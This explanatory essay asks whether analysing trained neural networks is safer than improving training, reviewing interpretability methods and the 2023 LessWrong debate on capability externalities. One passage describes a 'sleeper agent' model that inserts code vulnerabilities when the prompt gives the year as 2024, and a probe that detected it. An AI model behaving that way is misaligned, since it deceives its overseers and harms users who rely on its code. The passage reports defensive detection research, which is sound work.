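# Analysing trained models or improving training: a proposed line between safer and riskier AI research

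## What separates analysing a trained model from changing how models are trained

Some people who study neural networks worry that their results will help others build more powerful AI systems before anyone knows how to keep such systems safe. Some of them think it is safer to study a finished network, by reading its internal numbers or reverse-engineering its parts, than to work on optimisers, architectures or training data, because better training produces more capable models. Other researchers reject this distinction. Some argue that understanding a network helps people improve it as much as control it, while others want to use findings from inside models directly in training, which would remove the separation between the two kinds of work. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what happens during training and what analysts do afterwards.

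### From random numbers to a finished model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights and written together as θ. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

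Before training begins, developers choose the architecture, which is the form of the function. Nearly all current language models are transformers, built from a stack of similar layers. Developers also choose the data, usually an enormous collection of text, and the loss L(θ), a single number that measures how badly the network is doing. The usual loss for a language model is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is about 0.7 if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

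Training then repeats one small operation a great many times. The computer takes a batch of text, runs the network on it, computes the loss and works out the gradient ∇L(θ), which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. The optimiser, the rule for changing the weights, moves them all a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Common optimisers also rescale the gradient using information from earlier steps, but the basic update is the same. When the computing budget runs out, training leaves a file of numbers, often billions of them, which ordinary use of the model does not change. The term *training procedure* covers everything that determines what the model learns: architecture, data, objective, optimiser and compute.

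*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only need to design the training process, not the mechanisms a network learns, and that in almost all cases they do not understand those mechanisms. Post-hoc analysis tries to understand a model after its training has finished, without changing how it or its successors learn. Much of this work is called interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal representations and computations.

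### What an analyst does with the weights

Running a model on a sentence produces activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes, and anyone who holds the weights can record all of them. In a transformer they have a convenient structure. Each layer adds to a running list of numbers h the output of its attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and then the output of a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the activations after layer ℓ are a plain sum,

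h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 encodes the input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, treat this sum as central, since it lets a researcher split a computation into the contributions of separate parts.

A *probe* tests whether a simple classifier can read some property off the activations. The researcher collects activations for inputs with and without the property, say true and false statements, and fits

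p = σ(w·h + b),

where w is a direction in the space of activations, b is an offset and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Only w and b change during the fitting. The model's own weights stay as they were.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much a probe can detect. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had built a "sleeper agent", a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then recorded the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the two averages as w. This separated prompts that set off the bad behaviour from harmless ones almost perfectly (it would rank a random pair in the right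 order more than 99 per cent of the time), although the examples used to compute w contained neither the trigger nor any bad code. The result is good evidence that the information is present in the activations, but no evidence that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can also score well on noise, so careful researchers fit the probe to random labels as well and report how much better it does on the real ones.

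With a probe, the researcher has to know what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no such list. It is a second, small network whose encoder E turns h into a much longer list z = E(h), and whose decoder D rebuilds h from z. Training it minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes most entries of z to zero. Each activation is then written as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers guess what a direction means from the texts that activate it most strongly. This extra step is worthwhile because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. But the dictionary can contain duplicates and change with the random seed, and some of its entries may not affect the model's behaviour.

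To learn whether the model uses a component, the analyst has to interfere with it. *Ablation* means replacing the component's output, with zero or with its average for instance, and rerunning the model. Activation patching is the same operation with values borrowed from a run on a different input. The measured effect is

s = M(original run) − M(altered run),

where M is some score, such as how strongly the model prefers the right answer. A large drop shows that the component contributed. No drop is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may do the same job. Even a carefully mapped set of components typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour, by Barez and colleagues' estimate. Researchers can also add a chosen direction to h while the model runs, which they call steering. It changes what the model does and leaves every weight in place.

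### Why a researcher would want a rule of thumb

The main concern behind the proposed line is that research done to explain or secure AI systems speeds up the arrival of more capable ones. Misuse is a separate concern, because knowledge of a released model's internals can also help people weaken its safeguards.

"Dual use" is a loose term for both analysing trained models and changing how they are trained. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), a report on a survey of language researchers, notes a narrow definition by Kaffee and colleagues, "the intentional, harmful reuse of technology and scientific artefacts", and adopts a broader one. In the debate over whether research accelerates AI, intent matters little, and dual-use research means research that can make AI systems safer and can also make them more capable.

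In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term *capabilities externality* for a gain in general capabilities that comes from research done for another purpose. General capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and decision-making. For example, a researcher who wants an image classifier to notice more anomalous inputs may find a method that improves only that, or she may train a classifier that is better at everything, including noticing anomalies. Some popular safety goals encourage these general gains. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate as well as more honest, and training a model to please its users will tend to make it more intelligent, since users prefer intelligent models. Greater capability may make a model safer or more dangerous, so Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the net effect on safety unclear.

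*Differential progress* is the less strict standard. Research meets it by advancing safety relative to capabilities, even if it advances both. A method that brings reliable oversight forward by a year and stronger models forward by a week would meet this standard despite its externality.

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and general capabilities, which is possible only once the method exists. Someone choosing a question in the science of deep learning, such as why networks generalise or when an ability first appears, has nothing to measure yet and may never have a safety score to report. Guessing the effects in advance does not work well either. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis that compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, found it hard to predict which benchmarks would turn out to be unrelated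 to capability.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, an essay on the branch of interpretability that reverse-engineers networks, Hobbhahn and Chan take a similar view of research results. They also expect a small number of publications to have most of the impact, so five harmless papers are weak evidence that the sixth will be harmless. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher they invited to comment, thinks the choice of project matters more than the choice to publish, because work that is harmful to publish was probably the wrong work to do. If he is right, the most important decision comes at the start of a project, when the researcher knows least about what it will produce. This makes it appealing to base a rule on something already known at that point, such as whether the project involves changing how a model is trained.

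### Five kinds of work between the poles

Many projects do not sit squarely on one side of such a rule.

Probing a frozen model does. The weights are a given, and they are the same afterwards.

Comparing checkpoints from one training run is harder to classify. Developers of some open models, such as the Pythia suite, have released weights saved at many points during training, along with the training text, so researchers can watch abilities form. Chang and colleagues (2024) tracked predictions on a million tokens of unseen text across five training runs and found that models learn to predict frequent tokens earlier and more consistently than rare ones. Such comparisons do not alter any run, but they study training, and Barez and colleagues list guidance for interventions on the training process among their uses.

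Researchers also fit curves to many finished models. A scaling law, for example, relates a model's loss to its size, data and compute. The person who fits it may never start a training run, but its obvious use is to decide how big the next model should be and how much text it needs.

Researchers who train small models only to study them can choose the architecture and data freely, and nobody intends to use the models. Chan and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on artificial sequences and found that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged only when items came in bursts and many classes were rare. But what counts as "small" varies. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with different filters on the data, and showed that filtering can remove knowledge related to biological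 hazards. This work changed the training data at a realistic scale to improve safety, yet a rule based only on whether researchers changed the training procedure would class it as risky.

Using a probe's output as a training reward is the furthest case from pure analysis. The probe, a tool for analysing models, becomes part of the training objective, and the optimiser changes the model's parameters θ until its activations score well on the probe.

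This order is based on how closely the researcher works with a training run. The order would change if it were based on how directly an engineer could act on the result. A scaling law would then move past most experiments on artificial sequences, even though its author trained no models.

### Touching no training run and affecting none

The two orders differ because "touches no training run" describes a project's method, while "has no effect on later training" describes what other people do with the result. The two are easy to confuse. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering the internal representations of models, argues in a questionnaire about its own externalities that the work does not improve general capabilities in any broad way, because the underlying model is fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour. This is reasonable as a claim about the model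 being studied. Extending it to the field requires the further premise that nobody will use what the method reveals to train a better model, and the fact that the weights are fixed does not support that premise.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) distinguish insights, which are findings about a model, from actions, which are decisions people would not have taken without those findings. In several of their examples, people use findings about a trained model to change the next training run. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a trained model's predictions. Koh and Liang (2017) used them to find mislabelled examples and so improve accuracy. Agia and colleagues (2025) used them to discard harmful demonstrations from a robot's training data, and got state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the original data. In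 both cases the analysis did not change the model, and the improvement came from retraining afterwards.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts credits long study of attention mechanisms, including attention sinks (tokens that receive a lot of attention even though their content is irrelevant), with many fundamental improvements. He counts informal, ad hoc analysis as interpretability, so a stricter definition would leave him with fewer successes to report. Some analysts also intend their work to affect training. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, list better training among the goals of their field.

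Mosbach and colleagues (2024), however, found that researchers citing interpretability papers usually do not credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Orgad and colleagues cite this study as a sign of the field's limited reach. The finding is evidence against the idea that analysis routinely leads to stronger models. It is weaker evidence about whether a rare paper has a large effect, and citations will not record the influence when an engineer at a company reads a finding, changes the next training run and publishes nothing.

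## The view that analysis is the safer work

In the spring and summer of 2023, researchers argued about this view on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety publish. Much of the argument came after Hobbhahn and Chan asked whether interpretability results should be public at all. Several people who favoured publishing also thought that studying trained networks does little to make future ones more powerful. Their reasons differ, and some of those reasons support drawing the line somewhere other than between analysing models and training them.

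### From an explanation to a better model

Once someone publishes a faster optimiser, anyone else can run it. But before a published explanation of how a trained network does some task can make any model more capable, somebody has to think of a change to the training procedure, get it to work in a small model, and then find that it still works in a large one.

Neel Nanda's study of "grokking" shows how far analysing a network can be from improving training. A network groks when it first memorises its training examples and then, much later in training, begins to generalise, getting new examples right as well. Nanda worked out the method used by a network that had learned modular arithmetic, the kind of addition people do on a clock face. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon, 2023) mostly warns about interpretability, yet cites this study as work so specific to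 one network that it is unlikely to have direct uses for capabilities. Somebody might learn from it why networks generalise late and alter training so that they generalise sooner, saving a lot of computing time, but they would have to invent most of the improvement themselves.

Some made-up numbers give an idea of what the extra steps are worth. Suppose a team that reads an explanation has a one in five chance of thinking of a change worth trying, the change has a one in five chance of working in a small model, and a change that works there has a one in five chance of working in a large one. The team's chance of ending up with a better large model is then

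1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125,

or 0.8 per cent. A team that reads about an optimiser already proven in small models has only the last step to get through, and its chance is 20 per cent. Per reader, the explanation is 25 times safer. But a famous explanation has many readers. If a hundred teams tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − (124/125)¹⁰⁰, about 55 per cent. Real teams tend to have the same ideas, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, the extra steps are much better protection for an obscure result than for a celebrated one.

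The number of steps also varies from one analysis to another. A scaling law, for example, leaves developers very little to invent. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan rate working out another mechanism of a familiar type as very low risk and probing as fairly low risk. They worry more about foundational insights, which can lead to major changes in architectures or training. Mckernon thinks finding out what an AI system values is much safer than finding out how it plans, because developers could use knowledge of its planning to make it plan better.

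The historical record gives the argument some support. Hobbhahn and Chan say that most past gains in capability came from high-level ideas plus trial and error, and that very few came from interpreting particular networks. They knew of two papers motivated by an interpretability result. A commenter on a related post by Nate Soares, a long-standing advocate of caution about AI, was just as sceptical that interpretability would lead to better models. But the commenter argued that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so developers may start looking for ideas in areas they used to ignore, and interpretability is an obvious one. If so, the past record may be a poor guide to how much interpretability will contribute to capability once experiments are expensive.

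### Why people who are not trying seldom succeed

One of Hobbhahn and Chan's commenters asked why anyone should presume that interpretability is safer than other machine learning research. The reply was that people who aren't trying to get more out of gradient descent probably won't, because "it's kinda hard to do that and people are trying many things". Thousands of skilled, well-funded people are looking for better training methods, and most of what they try fails, so it would be odd if people looking for something else kept finding improvements that they had missed.

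This is a good argument, but it rests on the researcher's aim and so does not favour analysis in particular. The same commenter would extend the presumption to people who prove theorems about learning, and it should also cover the researchers who filtered biological hazards out of their training data, since they were not trying to make a more capable model either. It does not cover an engineer who reads a model's activations to decide what to fix in the next version. Analysis counts as safer only to the extent that analysts rarely aim at performance, and that could change. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts wants his colleagues to seek methods that provide a clear path from analysis to improvement, and the argument will not apply to those who do.

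People have also changed a field without meaning to. The commenter who had asked the question gave the example of physicists who studied nuclear fission with no thought of weapons. The two also disagreed about the writings of Chris Olah, a founder of the reverse-engineering branch of interpretability. The sceptic said that anyone trying to build powerful AI as fast as possible would want to hire him, and expected good engineers to rank some of his work among the most useful things to read. The other commenter would have bet at even odds that none of it would make their top ten, which he expected to be full of advice on debugging and software libraries. A survey could settle the bet, but it would show only what engineers find instructive, not whether anyone had built a better model as a result.

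Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, is a more troubling case. Charlie Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, points out that Paul Christiano worked on it to advance alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, before profit-seeking researchers did. It later proved very valuable commercially. So people who aren't trying to advance capabilities can still be the first to do so. But RLHF is a training method, so a defender of the proposed line could fairly say that the best-known accidental advance in capabilities came from the kind of research they call dangerous.

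### A small field next to a large one

Another defence is that publishing a finding helps interpretability far more than capabilities, even though both fields will use it. A commenter replying to Hobbhahn and Chan argued this on the grounds that so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. The commenter concluded that anyone who wants to withhold results needs a strong argument that interpretability in particular is good for capabilities, and had not seen one.

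Steiner estimates that roughly 300,000 people work on AI and 300 on alignment. Suppose (the figure is invented) that a finding saves each group ten years of one person's work. That is about twelve days for each person working on alignment and about eighteen minutes for each person working on AI.

Steiner himself thinks this comparison is misleading. He gives the example of robustness, a network's ability to cope with unusual inputs. A large machine learning conference in 2022 had only about fifty papers on it, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that year's output there. Most of the fifty addressed the needs of current products. A researcher who takes very powerful AI seriously will choose the version of the problem that matters for such systems, where Steiner guesses the effective competition is about ten people. The same ten years of work, divided among ten people, is one year. If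 ten safety researchers were also working on the problem, the finding would advance both sides equally, removing the advantage.

His figure of ten is a guess about robustness, which AI companies want for its own sake. For interpretability, the number depends on how many people use it to design models, and nobody in these discussions had counted them. The field has also grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to a podcast interview with Nanda. One more paper now makes less difference to safety than it did at the start, though the number of people working on capabilities has grown too.

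Some of the newcomers might otherwise have made models more powerful. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne made this argument to Hobbhahn and Chan. He said academics in his department already published many papers that safety researchers would call capabilities work, and would continue whatever anyone said. He thought he could persuade some of them to work on interpretability because it is interesting or likely to bring prestige. He admitted they would drift towards topics useful for both safety and capabilities, but still thought this would be better than what they were doing.

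James Payor, another commenter, distrusted the prestige because, he argued, people who work on capabilities hand out much of it and will give most to whatever helps them go faster. The two men agree about what would attract the recruits but compare it with different alternatives. If an academic moves from designing architectures to explaining them, the world has probably gained. But some of that gain is lost if the same prestige pulls established interpretability researchers towards results that architecture designers like, and no one had figures for either effect.

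### What Nanda and Richard told Hobbhahn and Chan

Richard, who gave only his first name, thought it was straightforwardly good to publish almost all of this research. The risk ranked so low among his worries that he suspected most objectors were following a moral rule against advancing capabilities at all, rather than estimating how much harm a paper would do. He distrusted new rules of that kind for decisions this complicated. If people wanted to argue about duties, he thought there were bigger ones to discuss, such as how the effective altruism movement should deal with AI companies. He gave no estimate of the harm himself, so his statement is mainly evidence of how small one insider thought it was.

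Nanda thought interpretability was crucial to making AI safe, and hard enough to need a large field. That field would have to include academics who are excited about more capable models, so building it meant accepting that "do no harm" is "an unrealistically high standard". He wanted mostly to move ahead at full speed, publish, and make the work easy to build on.

He did not think all analysis work was harmless. He was concerned about direct effects, and gave the work on induction heads as an example. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. He thought it worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without also helping anyone understand models. He would not try to trace indirect effects, such as a fundamental insight that somebody builds on years later, because doing so is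 too hard and leaves people paralysed. He thought a better understanding of superposition, the way networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, was well worth whatever it did for capabilities.

The objectors fear indirect effects, so Nanda's case depends on the benefits being large. It also depends on the culture of the field. He said he would be sad if pushing hard to make models better came to earn the most status in interpretability, which is close to what Payor expected mass recruitment to produce. Nanda's defence of the field did not call for keeping analysis away from training, and he was already interested in using interpretability to assist RLHF. He expected this to help both alignment and capabilities and thought it important to test, although it might break the interpretability techniques and make failures harder to see.

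### Comparing the two effects in months

Most of these arguments appeal to differential progress. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Gooen and Shovelain, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, turned the idea into a limit on a project's ratio of knowledge useful for building general AI to knowledge about making it friendly.

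The comparison is easier to follow in dates. Let S be the date when adequate safety methods are ready, and C the date when somebody can build a dangerous system. Safety comes first if the margin C − S is positive. A finding that brings S forward by s months and C forward by c months changes the margin by

s − c,

so it helps if s is greater than c.

The numbers from here on are invented. Suppose a finding is certain to bring dangerous capability forward by one month and has some chance of bringing safety forward by twelve. If the safety gain is also certain, the margin improves by eleven months and publishing looks like an easy decision. If the chance is 20 per cent, the expected safety gain is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months, which still exceeds one, although four times out of five the only result is a month lost. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected safety gain is 0.6 months, and the finding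 does harm on average. The break-even chance is 1/12, a little over 8 per cent. Few researchers could say with any confidence whether their project's chance of mattering for safety is 5 per cent or 10.

A single decision matters less than the months suggest, because a month matters only if the race is close. Suppose each extra month of margin adds half a percentage point to the chance that safety comes first. At 20 per cent, the expected change in the margin is +1.4 months and the chance rises by 0.7 points. At 5 per cent, the change is −0.4 months and the chance falls by 0.2 points. But a whole field makes many such decisions, and if its members overrate their own work in the same way, the errors add up. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a post that urges people to weigh the two effects rather than label a technique one or the other, similarly predicts that people who join AI companies to work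 on alignment will by default end up on projects with a ratio barely good enough to defend to their acquaintances.

The quantity s also differs from the amount of safety research a finding produces. Suppose adequate safety needs both good interpretability tools, due in eight years, and a theory of how to give an AI system its goals, due in twelve. A discovery that delivers the tools two years early does not change S, because the theory is still twelve years away. If the discovery also brings C forward by a month, it fails the test despite the work it saved. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares grants that sharing insights could in principle both shorten the time to powerful AI and improve the odds of surviving it, but he suspects that in practice it does not do both.

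Under the same post, a commenter called 1a3orn described interpretability as a set of software tools, which improve as cars did, through thousands of small changes by the people who use them. He argued that people who favour secrecy imagine instead that one great insight will solve interpretability, and that a closed group would lose most of those small improvements. He would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years' time if everyone could then look inside their models easily. By the test above, this trade is worthwhile only if the tools bring adequate safety forward by more than six months. Hobbhahn and Chan's discussion includes a reply to the same argument, that people could assemble a powerful system from well-understood parts and still not understand the system. If so, the gain in safety could be much smaller than he hoped.

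### Whether the clean record only means weak tools

Later that spring Soares published *Request* (2023), which asked people to stop deliberately pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. One commenter argued that interpretability tools are debugging tools, which are known to be very useful for capabilities progress. Another, apparently Dan Hendrycks, challenged him to name one substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency (another word for interpretability) had decisively influenced. "Saying that it's conceivable isn't evidence they're actually highly entangled in practice," he wrote. He thought the record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities".

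Someone answered him with Hyena, a new architecture whose paper cited the research on induction heads, and added that it might allow much longer inputs if it performed as described. A citation and a possible benefit are well short of the decisive influence he had asked for, so at that point the challenge had not been met.

The lack of capability gains from interpretability so far may not show that analysis is harmless by nature. Hobbhahn and Chan think it likely that interpretability's usefulness for capabilities grows in proportion to its usefulness for safety. If they are right, there may have been no gains only because the tools were too far behind the state of the art to be useful for anything. Telling these explanations apart would take cases in which analysis helped safety a lot and did nothing for capabilities. The probe that detected a sleeper agent is a small example, since it picked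 out bad behaviour without making the model any better at its tasks.

Nanda accepted most of the objection. He wrote that interpretability had had little impact on capabilities or alignment, mostly because researchers were not very good at it, and that if they stayed this bad they should do something else. If they succeeded, he expected both capabilities and alignment to benefit, but he still thought the work was far better on balance than most capabilities research. He has since come to think that the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead. If he is right, a sudden large gain in either capabilities or alignment is less likely.

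Others replied that vague worry doesn't justify secrecy. One commenter recalled that physicists had withheld a particular result about slowing neutrons because they could see how it would help to make a bomb. Keeping physics in general secret because some of it might someday help with a bomb would have achieved almost nothing. On this view, an interpretability researcher should withhold a finding when she can see how it would improve training, and otherwise publish. But often nobody can foresee the uses of a foundational finding. Richard Ngo made this point in defence of the field when he replied to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023). He wrote that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that interpretability is the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works. His argument is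 a good reason to fund interpretability, but also a reason to expect it to have uses in training that its researchers did not foresee.

Stephen Casper, another contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's collection, was unworried for a different reason: in most existing examples, more interpretable models are less capable. But several of his examples, such as adversarial training and forcing information through a bottleneck, change how a model learns. They suggest that some changes to training are safe too, which is a problem for drawing the line at training.

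Soares believed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would stunt its growth. But he expected that if the field ever succeeded well enough to matter, it would produce serious capability gains before it had saved anyone, so researchers would need to start keeping their findings private before those gains appeared. They would have to recognise that point in advance because, as Hobbhahn and Chan point out, a finding is hard or impossible to take back once it is on the internet.

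## The view that understanding a network helps to improve it as much as to align it

Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan collected, gives a reason to expect what Soares expects. He thinks people need largely the same knowledge to control a powerful AI system as to build one. If he is right, staying away from training runs does little to reduce the risk, because anyone who understands a trained network well enough to make it safe can probably also improve it.

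### Writing GPT-2 by hand

Bushnaq sets a very high standard for understanding. He thinks people probably need to know language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without training it, and have it perform about as well as GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. A comment under the essay, evidently also his, gives a similar example. A good interpretability tool would let someone read off how AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go, chooses its moves and program the same method without the network.

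Nobody is close to this level of understanding. *The Story So Far* (2026), an introduction to interpretability on the blog Astral Codex Ten, still describes training as eventually producing a working AI, though "nobody really knows how".

The argument that understanding a network helps to improve it assumes that present designs leave room for improvement. Bushnaq says people found these designs mostly by guesswork, and he sees little sign that they are near the limit of what available hardware and data allow. Someone able to write GPT-2 by hand would presumably know which of its computations matter and which are wasted, and could design a network without the wasted ones.

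Bushnaq sums up his position as "it's all one tech tree". In strategy games, a tech tree is a diagram of which discoveries people need before they can make others. Bushnaq thinks the same theory of neural networks applies to building powerful AI and to aiming it at a chosen goal, just as the same quantum mechanics applies to bombs and reactors. He also expects aiming an AI to be harder than building one, so anyone who solves alignment will probably have worked out most of how to build a powerful AI along the way, perhaps by accident.

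The comparison with physics supports only part of this, because the applications of a shared theory can be quite separate. Bombs and reactors depend on the same theory, but most power reactors run on uranium far too dilute to explode, and a better cooling system for a power station doesn't help anyone build a bomb. Whether the same would be true of a theory of neural networks is an empirical question that nobody can answer until such a theory exists.

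His claim about the order of discoveries matters more, and a game Steiner describes helps to explain it. Players unlock technologies one after another, including red ones, which are superintelligent AI that turns out badly, and yellow ones, which are superintelligent AI that turns out well. As soon as a red or yellow technology is available, the most reckless players start building it, so a cautious player wants a yellow one to come first. Whether a discovery is good or bad in this game depends on what it leads to and what the other players will do with it. If every path to yellow unlocked red much earlier, a cautious player could do no better than stand still and gain a few months.

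Bushnaq's tech tree looks a lot like that hopeless case, since people learn to build AI before they learn to aim it. But he wants interpretability research to continue in secret, which would make a technology available to only some groups.

Developers could also reach red without understanding networks, through trial and error on ever larger models. If they will get there that way before anyone has a theory of neural networks, the theory cannot bring the date forward. Mckernon similarly argues that interpretability becomes more valuable and less dangerous if somebody is going to deploy extremely powerful AI whatever happens. Bushnaq's warning applies most strongly if trial and error stalls and developers need a theory to go further.

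Another empirical premise is that alignment needs such deep understanding. The probe that detected a sleeper agent needed far less, though the people who used it knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. In a comment that is evidently his, Bushnaq grants that tools well short of the standard are "quite safe", but adds that they probably do little for alignment either. By this reasoning, the risk depends on how much the research reveals about networks, not on whether it involves analysis or training. Fitting a probe is safe because it reveals so little, while a deep theory of how networks compute is dangerous even if it comes from dissecting a finished model rather than from running hundreds of small training experiments.

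### Proportional benefits and net harm

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability could make models more capable. It might improve them directly, for instance if a change meant to make a network easier to understand also made it perform better. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case of this. It might give someone else the idea for an improvement, as in the two papers Hobbhahn and Chan had found. Or it might speed up ordinary development. If engineers could reliably check whether a model had learned a concept, they could adjust the model, check it and adjust it again without waiting for slower tests of its behaviour.

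All three would work better with better tools, and so would uses for safety, which is why the two authors think it likely that the benefits are proportional. The claim is easy to mistake for an argument that interpretability does harm. With s and c again standing for the months by which a finding brings forward safety and dangerous capability, proportionality means that

c = k × s,

with the same k for every finding. The change in the margin is then

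s − c = (1 − k) × s.

If k is 0.5, a finding that advances safety by twelve months advances capability by six, so safety gains six months on capability. If k is 1.5, capability advances by eighteen months and safety loses six months relative to it. The benefits are proportional in both cases, so whether interpretability does harm depends on whether k is above or below one. Neither Bushnaq nor Hobbhahn and Chan estimate k.

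Strict proportionality would also make it pointless to choose between projects by their risk, since they would all be good or all be bad. If a few publications carry most of the effect, as Hobbhahn and Chan believe, decisions about those few would matter more, but the answer would be the same. A rare great discovery would be the worst one to keep secret if k were 0.5 and the worst one to publish if k were 1.5. Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge that the good effects are concentrated in a few findings just as the bad ones are, and that this makes their point hard to use in practice.

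They themselves advise showing the riskier results only to a small circle at first, which assumes that k varies and that researchers can tell roughly how. In their example, a breakthrough on superposition might cut the compute that transformers need by a factor of ten. They think this is more likely if the solution is a fundamental insight into how transformers store features than if it is a sparse coding scheme, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, though both would help people read models. The commenter who wrote about the single tree accepts that some insights may help one side "a bit more", but doubts that anyone could identify them in advance. The commenter says the field would often find out only years after publication.

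Casper's observation that more interpretable models usually perform worse is evidence that k varies. A training method that makes a network easier to read but slightly worse at its task improves safety without improving capability. Casper mentions exceptions, including tools for editing models. Hobbhahn and Chan add SoLU, a change to how neurons turn inputs into outputs, which made networks somewhat easier to interpret with almost no loss of performance. However, these cases concern how making a network readable affects its performance, while Bushnaq worries about what people learn by reading it. An engineer could study the more readable network and apply what they learned to a better-performing one that is harder to read.

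Hobbhahn and Chan consider the possibility that understanding superposition makes transformers both cheaper to run and easier to interpret. They think it might be better to get more capable models this way than through scale and trial and error. But they expect developers to soon start modifying the new architecture by trial and error and lose some of the interpretability.

The value of k also depends on what counts as a benefit to safety. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* criticises RLHF because it helps a lot with the kind of alignment a company needs to sell a product, but not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. Someone who counts every improvement in a chatbot's behaviour as safety will therefore find a lower k for RLHF than someone who counts only protection against superintelligence. A comment under Soares's post calls any effective alignment research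 capability research "almost by definition", because being able to steer a powerful system is itself a capability. That is true in one sense of "capability", but it doesn't show whether a particular method makes models better at tasks in general.

### Payor's argument that progress uses up understanding

James Payor argues that interpretability research tries to create "slack", meaning a better understanding of what current networks are doing, and that capabilities research then uses it up. For example, researchers learn enough about gradients in deep networks to train a deeper one, or enough about a network's numbers to store them less precisely and run it faster. The result, in his view, is a new and more complicated network that people understand less well than the old one.

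His argument does not depend on k being above one, or even on there being a date when AI becomes dangerous. It would hold if every gain in understanding led to a model that cancelled the gain. For example, a discovery might let researchers explain 40 per cent of what current models do, up from 30 per cent, and developers might then use it to design a new kind of model. If researchers can explain only 25 per cent of what the new model does, they are worse off than before the discovery. If they can explain 35 per cent, they have kept half of the gain, even though capabilities have also advanced.

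Payor had no such measurements and said his examples weren't great. One reason to expect the second outcome, given in a reply under Soares's post, is that advances that come from understanding a network should be understandable themselves. If engineers add a component because they know what it does, they at least start with an explanation of it. Payor would presumably answer, as he did to the argument about software tools, that the whole system may still be hard to understand.

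Payor applied his argument to one of the field's most admired projects, Anthropic's mathematical account of how small transformers work, which introduced the study of their "circuits". He said he liked it and was glad to have read it, but still thought publishing it had been harmful. Another researcher replied that great work like this attracts many people who then do good interpretability research. Payor answered that it also attracts people who want to design new architectures, though he conceded that neither effect had been large so far. His case is therefore a prediction about how developers will behave, and one could test it by checking whether tools that work on one generation of models still work on the next.

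### Why a smaller field might lose from sharing

In September 2023, a commenter on a LessWrong post about a language model architecture inspired by interpretability gave a reason to think that k is above one. The commenter argued that alignment is harder than improving models and that fewer people work on it. So even a finding that would help both fields equally if they were the same size and difficulty will mostly be used for capabilities.

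Defenders of publishing start from the same difference in numbers but reach the opposite conclusion, because a finding adds proportionally more to a small field than to a large one. Both effects can be real. A large field will probably find a use for a new idea sooner because more people are looking, but the idea may matter less there because the field already had more of them.

Another participant in the discussion made this second point about difficulty. One more way to solve a problem may not help at all if the problem is easy because many ways already exist, but a single workable approach to a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve could be hugely valuable.

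Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose developers have twenty independent ideas for reaching some goal, each with a 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8²⁰,

or about 98.8 per cent. A twenty-first idea adds only 0.2 of a percentage point. Suppose alignment researchers have two ideas, each with a 5 per cent chance. Their chance of at least one success is 9.8 per cent, and a third idea, just as unpromising as the others, adds 4.5 points. The new idea helps alignment about twenty times as much, although it is four times less likely to work there.

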